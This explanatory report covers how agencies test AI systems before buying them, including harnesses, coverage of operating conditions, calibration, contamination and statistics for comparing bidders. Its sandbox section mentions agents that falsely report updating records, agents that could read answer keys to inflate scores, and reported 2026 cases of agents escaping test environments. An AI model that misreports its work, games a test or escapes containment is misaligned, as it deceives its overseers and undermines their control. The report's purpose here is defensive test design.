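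Freeman and colleagues warn that the system message can affect the output as much as the question does. The agency should therefore test with the system message that the public chatbot will have, because testing with a better one would measure a product that nobody will use.

The model replies, "You have 30 days from the date of your letter, so your appeal must reach us by 2 April." The harness records the exact text, the response time, the number of tokens and whether the model finished or reached a length limit. If the connection fails, the harness should record an error and try again, because counting a network fault as a wrong answer would unfairly lower the model's score.

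**Scoring.** A simple program finds "2 April" in the reply and passes it. It would also fail "April 2nd" and pass "the deadline is not 2 April". The agency therefore adds a second grader, a language model that uses a marking scheme to check the reply for conditions that are not in the rules. This grader flags the words "must reach us", because paragraph 14 only requires the claimant to send the appeal by the deadline. The date is right, but a claimant who posts the appeal on 1 April might wrongly conclude that it is too late. A caseworker reviews the flag and confirms it.

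For longer texts, testers often use measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. These measures are quick to compute and repeatable, but a summary saying the agency refused a claim can score nearly as well as one saying it granted the claim, since the two differ by a word or so.

**Repeating and aggregating.** The harness runs each of the 400 questions three times, and the date-and-fact checker passes 1,020 of the 1,200 answers, so the report could give the score as 85%. Suppose the model got 300 questions right all three times, 80 right once or twice, and 20 wrong every time. The score would then be 75% if a question counts only when all three answers are right, and 95% if one right answer is enough. The report should state which rule it uses and break the results down by topic so that the agency can see whether the model is weak on appeals.

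**Storing the run.** For row 212, the log holds the three replies and their scores, the product version, the date, the full prompt, the version of the agency's rules, the versions of both graders and the sampling settings. One of those settings is the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. If the score falls to 78% in October, the agency can use the log to check whether the vendor changed the model or a colleague edited the system message.

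### Testing a classifier instead

The same run is much simpler when the system chooses from a fixed list of labels. Virginia Tech's first trial of its design used a classifier that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry data.

| | Vehicle detector | Radio-signal classifier | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A drone frame | A short stretch of signal | A question and its instructions |
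| Right answer | Boxes that people drew | The modulation type | A date or fact, plus a marking scheme |
| Output | Boxes with labels | One of four types | Free text |
| Scoring | Overlap of boxes, then precision and recall | Matching labels | Text matching, a model grader or an expert |
| Main difficulty | Labelling enough frames | Making signals realistic | Deciding what counts as a good answer |

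Freeman and colleagues wrote a program that generates radio signals. It first specifies each signal's frequency, bandwidth, start time, duration and type, then produces the signal. These specifications also serve as the correct answers for scoring, so nobody has to label the signals by hand. The program can also turn the result into a picture of the radio spectrum with a box around each signal, which lets testers evaluate object detectors on radio data. The 2024 version added only a simple form of receiver noise, which limits the signals' realism, so a high score on them is limited evidence of how a system would perform on a crowded battlefield.

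The team trained several neural networks on 12,000 generated signals of four types, all at the same fairly low noise level. It then tested them on sets of 2,000 signals, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio in steps from 10 decibels to −10, where the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. At 10 decibels, an ordinary network gave the correct type a probability near 1. As the noise increased, that probability dropped abruptly towards zero for many signals. The team also averaged the probabilities from a group of ten networks. The group was less confident on clean signals, but its confidence fell more smoothly. An operator might reasonably prefer the group, because its falling confidence gives some warning that conditions have become too difficult.

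This kind of test needs a model interface that returns the probability of every label, but the prototype's scoring functions take only the label that the model chose. The test can't be run if a vendor's API returns only the chosen label.

Even a classifier's scorer involves policy choices. NIST's voluntary evaluation scheme includes a test in which models look for public safety events in images. It has 3,000 trials, and NIST's *AITE Overview* gives its metric as a detection cost function. In its usual form, this function charges a model for both kinds of error:

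cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate × share of images without one)

Suppose that 5% of images show an event and that a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Model A misses 20% of events and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images, for a weighted error of about 0.15 per image. Model B misses 10% and raises false alarms on 12%, for a weighted error of about 0.16, so A ranks slightly ahead. If a miss instead counts twenty times as much as a false alarm, A's weighted error rises to about 0.25 and B's to 0.21, and B ranks ahead. Because the weight given to a miss can decide which model ranks first, in a purchase it should probably be set by someone who answers for the mission.

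### Why the language-model harness was unfinished

Freeman and colleagues found the classifier harness fairly straightforward because good open-source tools exist and the measures are settled. An image classifier typically needs one test dataset. For language models, the team counted more than 40 benchmarks and still found large gaps.

Its survey looked for published tests of quality, safety and speed for eight tasks, including answering questions, summarising, and picking out names of people and places. Speed tests were easy to find because the same measures work for every task. The team found more than ten benchmarks for factual accuracy in answering questions, but none for the quality of a model's explanations in any of the eight tasks, and none for whether a model leaks private information when it summarises. An agency that wanted a tool to summarise case files in 2024 would have had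 to write that privacy test itself.

Some qualities are also hard to measure separately. When the chatbot gives the wrong appeal date, it may have misread the question, miscounted the days or relied on an outdated rule, and you often can't tell which from the answer alone. Other qualities conflict, such as accuracy and brevity in a summary. A harness can report both, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter text. The team concluded that generative AI needs more research on measures, datasets and balancing such goals. It released the survey, the five-step procedure and a set of tutorials for language models, but demonstrated the prototype harness only on radio signals.

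The survey is now two years old, and its example models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are far behind current ones. The software side has become much easier since then, because general-purpose harnesses for language models are free to download. What counts as a good summary of a case file is still an open question, and a better execution engine will not resolve it.

### Common interfaces

Separate parts are useful only if they fit together. Suppose a test team has five detectors and four datasets from different sources. If every pairing needs its own connecting code, the team has to write 20 pieces, but if everything follows one standard, it needs at most nine, one for each detector and dataset. In *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation*, Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues say that many test tools exist but that the difficulty of combining them is a practical obstacle.

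The DoD's main attempt to fix this is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme that supplies test software. In November 2022 CDAO asked industry for prototypes that could test image classifiers and object detectors, as Bennet reported in *DoD office launches software prototype challenge for AI test and evaluation* (2022). CDAO's slide presentation *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* explains that JATIC covers only model testing, partly because the same tools can serve many missions. Testing a whole system requires more knowledge of the mission.

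The presentation lists tools from several companies and laboratories. IBM's library provides attacks on models and defences against those attacks. One tool from MORSE Corp looks for labelling errors by comparing the labels with the model's predictions, and another produces the test report as a PowerPoint file. CDAO offers a ready-made platform called RAVEN for teams without their own infrastructure.

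The standard that holds these tools together is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five types of component:

- A dataset gives access to single items, each with an input, a target (the right answer) and metadata.
- A data loader groups items into batches.
- An augmentation changes a batch, for example by blurring the images.
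- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the targets.

The drone programme might want to know how well its detector works with a poorer camera. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes how a JATIC tool that makes realistic changes to images can act as a MAITE augmentation. The tester places the tool between the data loader and the detector and runs the test again. The detector, dataset and metric stay the same, so any fall in recall comes from the change to the images. To test a rival's detector, the tester swaps the model component and repeats both runs.

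MAITE can automatically check that a model has the expected functions and returns data of the expected type, but not that the data mean what the metric assumes. For example, one detector might describe a box by two opposite corners and another by its centre, width and height. Both return four numbers, so both pass the check, but a metric that expects corners would give the second detector a very poor score. It is therefore sensible to run a few images with known results before trusting a new component.

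The standard has a larger gap in record-keeping. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page lists reproducibility and traceability among the things JATIC's products address, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that MAITE has no standard for how to assemble a full test and so no central way to record one. Two teams could use the same components in a different order, get different scores and have trouble working out why.

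MAITE is also meant for models that learn from labelled examples, according to PyPI's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*, so it doesn't suit a chatbot well. Inspect suits many of the systems that MAITE doesn't, including chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in 2024 as free, open-source software. An Inspect test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver covers everything between the question and the final answer, which may be a single request to the model or a long loop in which an agent uses tools. For the heating-grant question, the dataset would hold row 212, the solver would add the system message and call the chatbot, and the scorer would look for the date.

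Inspect connects to the main commercial APIs and to models on the tester's own computers, and switching between them can be as simple as changing the model's name in a command. It also logs each run, including the messages and settings, and testers can open the log in a viewer. MAITE, by contrast, standardises the components and leaves the tester to assemble them. A defence programme that buys both a vehicle detector and a report-writing assistant might well use both Inspect and MAITE, with its own code to combine the results.

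### Calling an API or hosting the weights

Freeman and colleagues want a harness to work whether testers call a language model through the vendor's API or host its weights themselves. Calling the API requires no special hardware, but it does need a stable internet connection. Hosting the weights requires powerful computers and a vendor willing to share them.

Whether the agency hosts the model or reaches it through a vendor's API also affects how far a tester can trust a repeat run. An agency that hosts the weights can compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any byte does, and use it to prove that two runs tested the same model. When the vendor serves the model through an API, it can change the model, a safety filter or a hidden instruction without changing the product's name. The harness can record the version the API reports and send a small set of fixed questions every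 day to look for changes in the answers, but both are weaker evidence than a copy of the file.

When an agency hosts its own copy of a model for testing, that copy may lack the vendor's filters or run with different settings, so even highly repeatable results may not apply to the service that staff will use. Testing the deployed version of a public chatbot usually means calling its API, while testing a detector deployed on a drone means running the model's weights, ideally on the drone's own computer.

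As a compromise, the vendor can install the model in a cloud that the government controls, where the harness calls it through an API. The test questions stay on government computers, and the vendor can still keep the agency's testers from inspecting the weights. This takes more setup than an ordinary API account, so it makes most sense for sensitive test data or large contracts.

### Why agents need an isolated environment

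When a chatbot gives a wrong answer in a test, the answer goes into a log and does no harm. But an agent that reads appeals, updates case records and emails claimants could mistakenly change a real person's payments if the harness connected it to the agency's real systems. The harness therefore gives the agent an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, with a copy of the case database, invented claimants and a mail server that delivers nothing.

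Isolation also makes the scores meaningful. If the agent's first attempt leaves a corrected case record, its second attempt starts with part of the work done, so the harness has to restore the environment to the same starting point before every attempt. After each attempt, it can score the state of the database as well as the agent's account of its work. An agent may report that it has updated a record when it hasn't, and a scorer that reads only the final message would pass it.

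The answer key, the scorer and the log should sit outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read or edit them. An agent with access to the whole test machine might find the answer key while searching for something else, and a perfect score would then not show that it could do the task. Inspect, for example, can run an agent's commands inside a container, a sealed-off section of a computer with its own files, while the scoring happens outside.

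A container is a fairly weak barrier because it shares the core of the operating system with the host machine. A virtual machine, which simulates a complete computer, is stronger, and a separate physical machine with no outside network is stronger still. The right level of isolation depends on what the agent can do. An agent that sorts emails may need only a container, but one that a cyber unit is testing for its ability to break into networks needs much stronger isolation. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that agents got out of test environments at AI companies in 2026, and that by August the White House was working with firms on secret safety measures.

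Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up a changed regulation or deal with a website that is down, although it will have to do both in deployment. Testers can put saved copies of websites and simulated services inside the sandbox, which keeps the test safe and repeatable. The copies take effort to build and go out of date, so an agency has to budget for maintaining them along with the test questions. MYSTIC DEPOT's request for safe audits of agents, including on air-gapped networks, implies a lot of this work, because everything the agent would normally find online has to be in the sandbox before the test begins.

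## How do testers choose conditions that stand for the places a system will be used?

Testers first list the conditions that could affect how well a system works, such as weather, light and camera angle. They then check that the test set contains enough combinations of those conditions. They also compare the test set with the model's training data, because a model usually does worse on combinations missing from that data.

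An average score can't replace this work. Suppose the vehicle detector finds 92% of trucks in clear weather, 80% in rain and 40% in fog. In a dry region with clear weather 80% of the time, rain 15% and fog 5%, it finds about 88% of trucks on average. On a coast where the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, it finds 74%. A convoy commander who saw only these averages would not know that the detector misses most trucks in fog.

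Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform, showed a similar gap in Pentagon data. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, but less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report. Human analysts scored 84%. The current version of Maven may do better.

The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers expects most programmes to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A model may fail in conditions scattered among ordinary ones, so testing only the extremes can miss these failures.

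### Listing the operating conditions

Engineers who test self-driving cars call the conditions that a system must handle its operational design domain. The definition that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. A defence programme can describe its operating conditions in much the same way, as a list of factors with a few levels each. A very short list for the vehicle detector might be:

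- **Weather:** clear, rain or fog
- **Light:** day or night
- **Camera angle:** high (looking steeply down) or low (looking towards the horizon).

Testers have to divide continuous factors, such as the drone's height, into ranges before they can count combinations, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes. The choice of ranges affects the result. If one range runs from 100 to 500 metres, frames all taken at 120 metres will make the whole range look tested.

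The factors for a benefits chatbot are harder to choose. They might include the topic, the language, whether a claimant or a relative is asking, and whether the question contains a mistake. Researchers have started to use the approach beyond drone and satellite images. Publications in Virginia Tech's *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation* include 2025 papers on testing language models with combinations of conditions and on using coverage to detect bias in face-recognition datasets.

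Even a short list of factors can produce too many combinations to test. Ten factors with four levels each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each combination on 100 labelled frames would require more than 100 million frames.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small combination of conditions, often every pair, instead of every complete combination. The method comes from ordinary software, where most failures involve only a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). Accidents can also result from a few conditions occurring together. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. A detector might find white trucks against dark trees and dark trucks against a bright sky, but miss a white truck against a bright sky.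 A test set with many white trucks and many bright skies could still lack examples of the two together.

### Measuring coverage

Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a dataset contains. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here t is the number of factors in each combination, Dᵗ is the set of combinations of that size in dataset D, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of that size. The vertical bars denote the number of combinations in a set. Combinations that can't occur, such as direct sunlight at night, aren't valid.

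Suppose the drone programme has only three frames: clear-day-high, rain-day-high and clear-night-high. The factors above have 16 possible pairs of levels:

| Factors | Possible pairs | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 6 | clear-day, rain-day, clear-night | rain-night, fog-day, fog-night |
| Weather and angle | 6 | clear-high, rain-high | clear-low, rain-low, fog-high, fog-low |
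| Light and angle | 4 | day-high, night-high | day-low, night-low |

The frames contain 7 of the 16 pairs, so pairwise coverage is about 0.44. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the number, because the programme can use it to decide what to film next. Here it needs footage of fog, rain at night and anything from a low angle.

Coverage also depends on t. The same three frames contain five of the seven individual levels (0.71) but only three of the 12 complete combinations (0.25), so a vendor that reports coverage should also state t, the factors and their levels.

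Six frames cover all 16 pairs: clear-day-high, clear-night-low, rain-day-low, rain-night-high, fog-day-high and fog-night-low. Testers call such a set a covering array. The reduction is larger with more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 complete combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair. Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that, for a fixed number of levels per factor, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

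A very large dataset can still have low coverage. Freeman and colleagues used their radio-signal generator to produce two datasets of 1,100,000 signals each, with operating conditions defined by centre frequency, bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio. The first dataset spanned the full range of every factor and had a pairwise coverage of 1.0. The second spanned half of the frequency range, a quarter of the bandwidth range and three-quarters of the signal-to-noise range, and its pairwise coverage was 0.175. Coverage fell so far because a pair of levels is missing whenever either level is missing. The team calculated these figures with CODEX, a Virginia Tech tool that also lists the missing combinations.

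Full coverage is still a fairly low standard for AI. Many faults in ordinary software appear every time a particular combination occurs, so a single test can find them. A trained model learns from repeated examples, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one appearance of a combination in the training data may not be enough to influence it. Testing also needs more than one example, because a single frame of fog at night covers that pair but gives almost no information about recall on foggy nights. Testers therefore also have to choose a sample size for each pair.

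The Department of Defense guidebook warns that conventional test designs can make an AI system look more predictable than it is, because they assume that performance changes smoothly between tested conditions. Testers may need to space conditions more closely and search for failures by using each result to choose the next test.

### Comparing test data with training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. It can lower performance considerably. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a detector trained further on a small number of real images had an average precision of 0.643 on test images similar to them and 0.466 on images from outside that distribution. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both false alarms and misses.

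Testers can look for some kinds of shift before they run the model. Set-difference coverage is the share of the combinations in the test set that are absent from the training set:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

T is the test set, S is the training set, and the backslash means "in the first but not in the second". A value of 0 means that every combination in the test set also appears in the training set, and 1 means that none does.

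Suppose the vendor trained the detector on the three frames above, and the government tests it on two others, rain-night-high and clear-day-low. The test frames contain six pairs. Three of them (rain-night, clear-low and day-low) are absent from the training frames, so the set difference is 3/6, or 0.5. Swapping the two sets gives 4/7, or about 0.57.

Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to classify aircraft in images of Southern California. It did worse in Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse in the south. The northern images covered more of the pairs of conditions found in the south than the southern images covered of those found in the north. Adding a few images from the new region to the training data also helped more when researchers picked images with combinations the data lacked than when they picked the same number at random.

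Freeman and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar combinations with two more sets of radio signals, which had no pairs in common. The model did worse when all the combinations were unfamiliar (a set difference of 1) than when none were (a set difference of 0). This supports the use of coverage, but the sets also had different noise levels, which may have contributed to the gap. The experiment covered only the two extremes, so a programme with a set difference of 0.3 can't use it to predict how much performance it will lose.

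*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) varied the shift gradually in a newer experiment on how well transformers, the type of network behind most language models, handle new combinations of operations. Accuracy fell as the mix of pairs of operations in training moved further from the mix in the test. This shift can also make the training examples less varied, which could lower accuracy by itself. In a related test that changed the positions of the operations, a smaller but still significant effect of coverage remained after the researchers subtracted the effect of reduced variety.

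The relationship is less simple when a combination is present but rare. In a pilot study with one public dataset and several older model types, Lanus and colleagues found that an uneven mix of combinations sometimes lowered and sometimes raised performance. Adding more data did not always correct the effect.

For now, set-difference coverage is probably more useful for designing tests than for forecasting scores. A tester can build one test set from combinations of conditions that appear in the training data, to check that the model learned them, and another from combinations that don't, to see how it performs on those. The buyer needs to know the training conditions to do this, but a vendor may not want to hand over its images. CODEX works from tables of metadata, so the vendor could supply only the weather, light and angle of each image.

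### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Operators can deal with unfamiliar conditions more easily if a system's stated confidence falls when its accuracy does. Confidence apparently did not fall in one Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which was right about 25% of the time while its confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021). The program had performed well when the sensor viewed one missile at a slant, but it did badly with data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

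The public evidence for this case is thin, because it comes from spoken remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, and the article gives no sample size. Defense One reported a test of an experimental program, not the use of a fielded system, although Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". Simpson blamed the training data. That is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the reported result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Changing one factor at a time would have helped to separate their effects.

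A harness can check for overconfidence by grouping predictions by the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of the predictions it makes with about 90% confidence should be correct. Testers need to repeat the check for each important condition, since a model may be well calibrated in clear weather but overconfident in fog.

Neural networks are prone to overconfidence partly because of how they produce probabilities. The final layer usually applies a function called softmax, which converts the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After training, a network may switch to the wrong answer with high confidence when given a difficult input. That may be why the single network's confidence in the correct signal type fell so abruptly in Virginia Tech's noise experiment, while the average confidence of ten networks declined smoothly. The ten networks can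 give different answers for a difficult signal, which makes their average less extreme.

Freeman and colleagues found a similarly smooth decline with two other methods, dropout and a Bayesian network. Dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the results. A Bayesian network learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the results over samples from those ranges. But the Bayesian network had trouble telling two of the four signal types apart, so a buyer should check accuracy as well as confidence. Running ten networks also takes about ten times as much computation as running one, which may be too much for a small drone.

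Methods for estimating uncertainty can also fail when the task changes. *CS-WCP* (2026) examined methods for language models that judge other models' answers. These methods give a set of possible verdicts that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. A standard method with settings from one task missed its target in 128 transfers to other tasks. A method designed for such shifts missed in 48, but it usually returned both possible verdicts, which helps the user little. An agency that uses a model to grade its chatbot's answers therefore can't assume that confidence figures from housing questions will hold for tax questions.

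### Synthetic test data

When conditions are hard to film, testers can fill the gaps with synthetic data, which they make by altering real images or generating new ones. The drone programme, for example, may have no footage of trucks in fog at night, and few governments have pictures of an adversary's missiles from every angle.

Synthetic data also let testers change the light, weather or blur while keeping everything else in the scene the same, as *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) explains. Any change in the score then has a fairly clear cause. The review also describes work by van Breugel and colleagues in which synthetic test data gave better estimates of performance on small subgroups and under changed conditions than limited real data did.

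A model may respond to something in synthetic images that real ones lack, or miss something that only real images contain, so its score on synthetic images can be lower or higher than its score on real ones. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, possibly because the synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), four detectors all scored higher on synthetic drone images than on real ones in one of the two test cases.

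For a buyer choosing between bidders, the order of the scores matters more than their level. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) found slightly lower scores on synthetic street scenes but the same ranking of models. In the drone study, synthetic images of road debris led to the same choice of detector as real ones, but in the other case the top-scoring detector changed. A ministry that relied on synthetic images alone could therefore buy the wrong product.

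The Department of Defense guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic data with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways the items in a dataset vary. Very different results suggest a flaw in the synthetic data. Similar results are weaker evidence that the synthetic data is sound, because developers rarely know in advance which features a model will rely on.

A more direct check is to collect some real frames in the same conditions and see whether the bidders' detectors rank in the same order as they do on the synthetic frames. Even 200 real frames of trucks in fog could reveal a large disagreement, though probably not a small one. If the programme can't collect any, it should at least report the synthetic scores separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

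### Factors that nobody listed

The main objection to combinatorial coverage is that it measures only the factors someone thought to list. A test set could include every pair of values for weather, light and angle but no frames from a camera with a dirty lens, and its coverage would still be 1.0. Lanus and Freeman accept that leaving out an important factor or including an unimportant one can make the results misleading. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, many of the factors that matter for AI systems are unknown, and programmes will need more data to identify them.

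Experiments can show which of the listed factors matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a method in which researchers train a new model from scratch for each combination, leaving that combination out of the training data, and then test the model on a set that contains every combination. If the model does significantly worse on the combination it never saw, that combination is important. For satellite images of aircraft, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither.

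The Air Force program may have failed because of viewing angle, so testers shouldn't drop a factor just because it made no difference to another system. Most buyers also can't use the method, because it requires the training data and a new model for every combination. And it can't show how much a dirty lens matters if nobody recorded the state of the lens.

Testers can find some of the missing factors by looking for what a model's errors have in common. Seif and colleagues plotted their detector's errors and found most of them near the edges of the frame. Testers can also add a random sample of real operational footage, which should contain dirty lenses about as often as they occur in the field, though it may miss rarer problems.

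Operators may name factors that engineers overlook. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told a reporter that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times. A list written from footage of a peacetime training area might not include camouflage at all. (Inputs that an enemy designs specifically to fool the model need separate tests.)

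Testers can also compare datasets without naming any factors. In their noise experiment, Freeman and colleagues used the signals' features to calculate a "transfer distance" between the training and test signals, which grew as the noise increased. A similar measure for images might show that footage from a dirty lens differs from the training data, but someone would still have to find out why. The Department of Defense guidebook describes measures of similarity between datasets, including combinatorial coverage, as current research topics. It adds that measures for comparing the data with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so programmes will probably have to rely on expert judgment early in development.

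The objection is correct, but it is a better reason to improve the list than to abandon it. A test set chosen without a list can omit dirty lenses just as easily, and a reviewer would have more trouble noticing. A drone operator reading a written list can see in a few minutes that it omits the state of the lens. The programme can then add it, collect the missing frames and review the list again whenever the detector misses a truck for no obvious reason.

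## When does a test score mislead the buyer?

A test set can cover the right conditions and still mislead a buyer about which product is better. Suppose an agency runs two vendors' chatbots on the same 400 benefits questions. Chatbot A gets 328 right (82%) and chatbot B gets 316 (79%). Chatbot A may be the better product, but luck, leaked questions, settings that suit it or a lenient grader could also produce a three-point lead.

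### Chance differences between bidders

The 400 questions are a sample of everything the public might ask, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. If the agency treats the two scores as results from separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 400) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points

On this calculation, A could be 8.5 points better than B or 2.5 points worse. But the calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for A is usually hard for B too, so an unluckily hard set lowers both scores and affects the difference much less. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at where the models disagree:

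| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 302 | 26 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 58 |

The margin now depends mainly on the 40 questions that only one model got right:

1.96 × √(26 + 14 − (26 − 14)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The range runs from B being 0.1 points better to A being 6.1 points better, so the test still doesn't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 40 tosses split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

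This doesn't show that the models are equal either. If A is three points better and the two still disagree on 10% of questions, the agency would need about 870 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could also state in the call for bids that it will treat scores within the margin as tied and decide on price. The paired method needs each model's result on each question, so a buyer that receives only the two total scores from an outside tester can't use it.

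### Variation between runs

A model can also score differently on the same questions from one day to the next. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. One remaining cause is how a provider's computers process requests in batches.

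Repeating each question reduces this noise, but less than asking the same number of new questions would. In the heating-grant test, the chatbot answered 400 questions three times each and scored 85%. A tester who counted these as 1,200 independent answers would report a margin of error of 2.0 points, which is too small because three answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. If half of the 80 questions with mixed results were answered correctly once and half twice, averaging the attempts for each question first gives a margin of about 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for a single attempt at each question.

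Keller and colleagues propose a more complete method in their report for NIST. They use a generalized linear mixed model to jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and to separate variation between questions from variation between attempts. In tests on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks, the method in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report also found that published margins of error often come from a method that doesn't match the score reported with them. A buyer should therefore ask how a vendor calculated its margin of error.

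An average score can also hide the pattern of errors. One chatbot might fail on the same 20% of questions every time, while another fails on a different 20% each day. Staff can learn to handle the first chatbot's weak topics themselves, but they would have to check every answer from the second. Researchers at Princeton University similarly argued to NIST in March 2026 that accuracy is necessary but insufficient as a test objective. They based this on more than 500 runs of 14 models, scored on twelve measures of reliability.

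### Contamination

A model trained on the test questions can score well by repeating memorised answers. Training on questions in the same format may also raise a model's score, even if the training data included none of the test questions. An agent with internet access can also find the answers online during the test.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, published a comparison of four models in May 2026. It ran them on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software problems, and on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept private. PortBench tasks require a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language.

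| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's model by 7 points on the public benchmark and by 34 on the private one. A buyer who saw only the public scores might have chosen DeepSeek's model, believing it was nearly as good and probably cheaper.

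The table doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini lost even more points than DeepSeek's model did, so PortBench may just be harder for weaker models. The two benchmarks also test different skills, and PortBench gives partial credit. In July 2026, CAISI again found a large gap on its own uncontaminated software benchmark, where GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored significantly lower than Opus 4.6.

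An agency can check for contamination by having the same staff write new questions in the same way as the old ones. Suppose model A scores 90% on last year's published questions and 78% on the new ones, while model B scores 84% and 83%. B did about as well on both sets, so the new questions can't be much harder in general, and contamination is a likely explanation for A's drop.

### Prompts, tools and token budgets

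A harness gives every model instructions, a set of tools and a limit on how much text it may produce, and each of these choices can favour one vendor. An agent that works in many small steps may run out of tokens on a task it would otherwise have finished. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because the system prompt, agent software and token budget differ. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task on that benchmark and a million on PortBench, weighting different kinds of token differently.

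Published results often leave these details out. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in one pass, so the exact averages are uncertain, but a buyer can't assume that two published scores on the same benchmark came from tests run the same way.

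Using identical settings for every bidder isn't always fair, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. The Network recommends that testers always score outputs in the same way, but decide how far to standardise prompts based on the purpose of the test. For a purchase, the agency could let each bidder write its own system message and practise on sample questions, then freeze the settings and run the real test with the same spending limit for everyone.

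A spending limit is more useful to a buyer than a token limit. At the developers' listed prices, DeepSeek's output tokens cost about 23% less than those of GPT-5.4 mini. But CAISI found that, on tasks both models solved, DeepSeek's model cost from 53% less to 41% more to use in total across seven benchmarks.

The practice questions must be separate from the final test, or the settings will fit the test too closely. The Network suggests trying things out on two to five questions and, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the total and keeping 20–30% for the reported score. With 400 questions, that would leave roughly 100 for the final test, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of almost 8 points. An agency comparing close bids should probably tune on a much smaller share.

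A model can also score badly because someone installed it incorrectly or compressed it too much. To rule this out, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An agency that hosts a bidder's model can do the same with one of the bidder's published results, and should look for a fault in its setup if the scores differ widely.

### Errors by graders

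Human graders can create a false difference between bidders if one person marks one bidder's answers and a stricter colleague marks another's. The same people should mark every bidder's answers, without knowing which bidder's system produced them. Two people should also mark some of the answers independently, so that the agency can see how often they disagree and rewrite the parts of the marking scheme that cause the disagreements.

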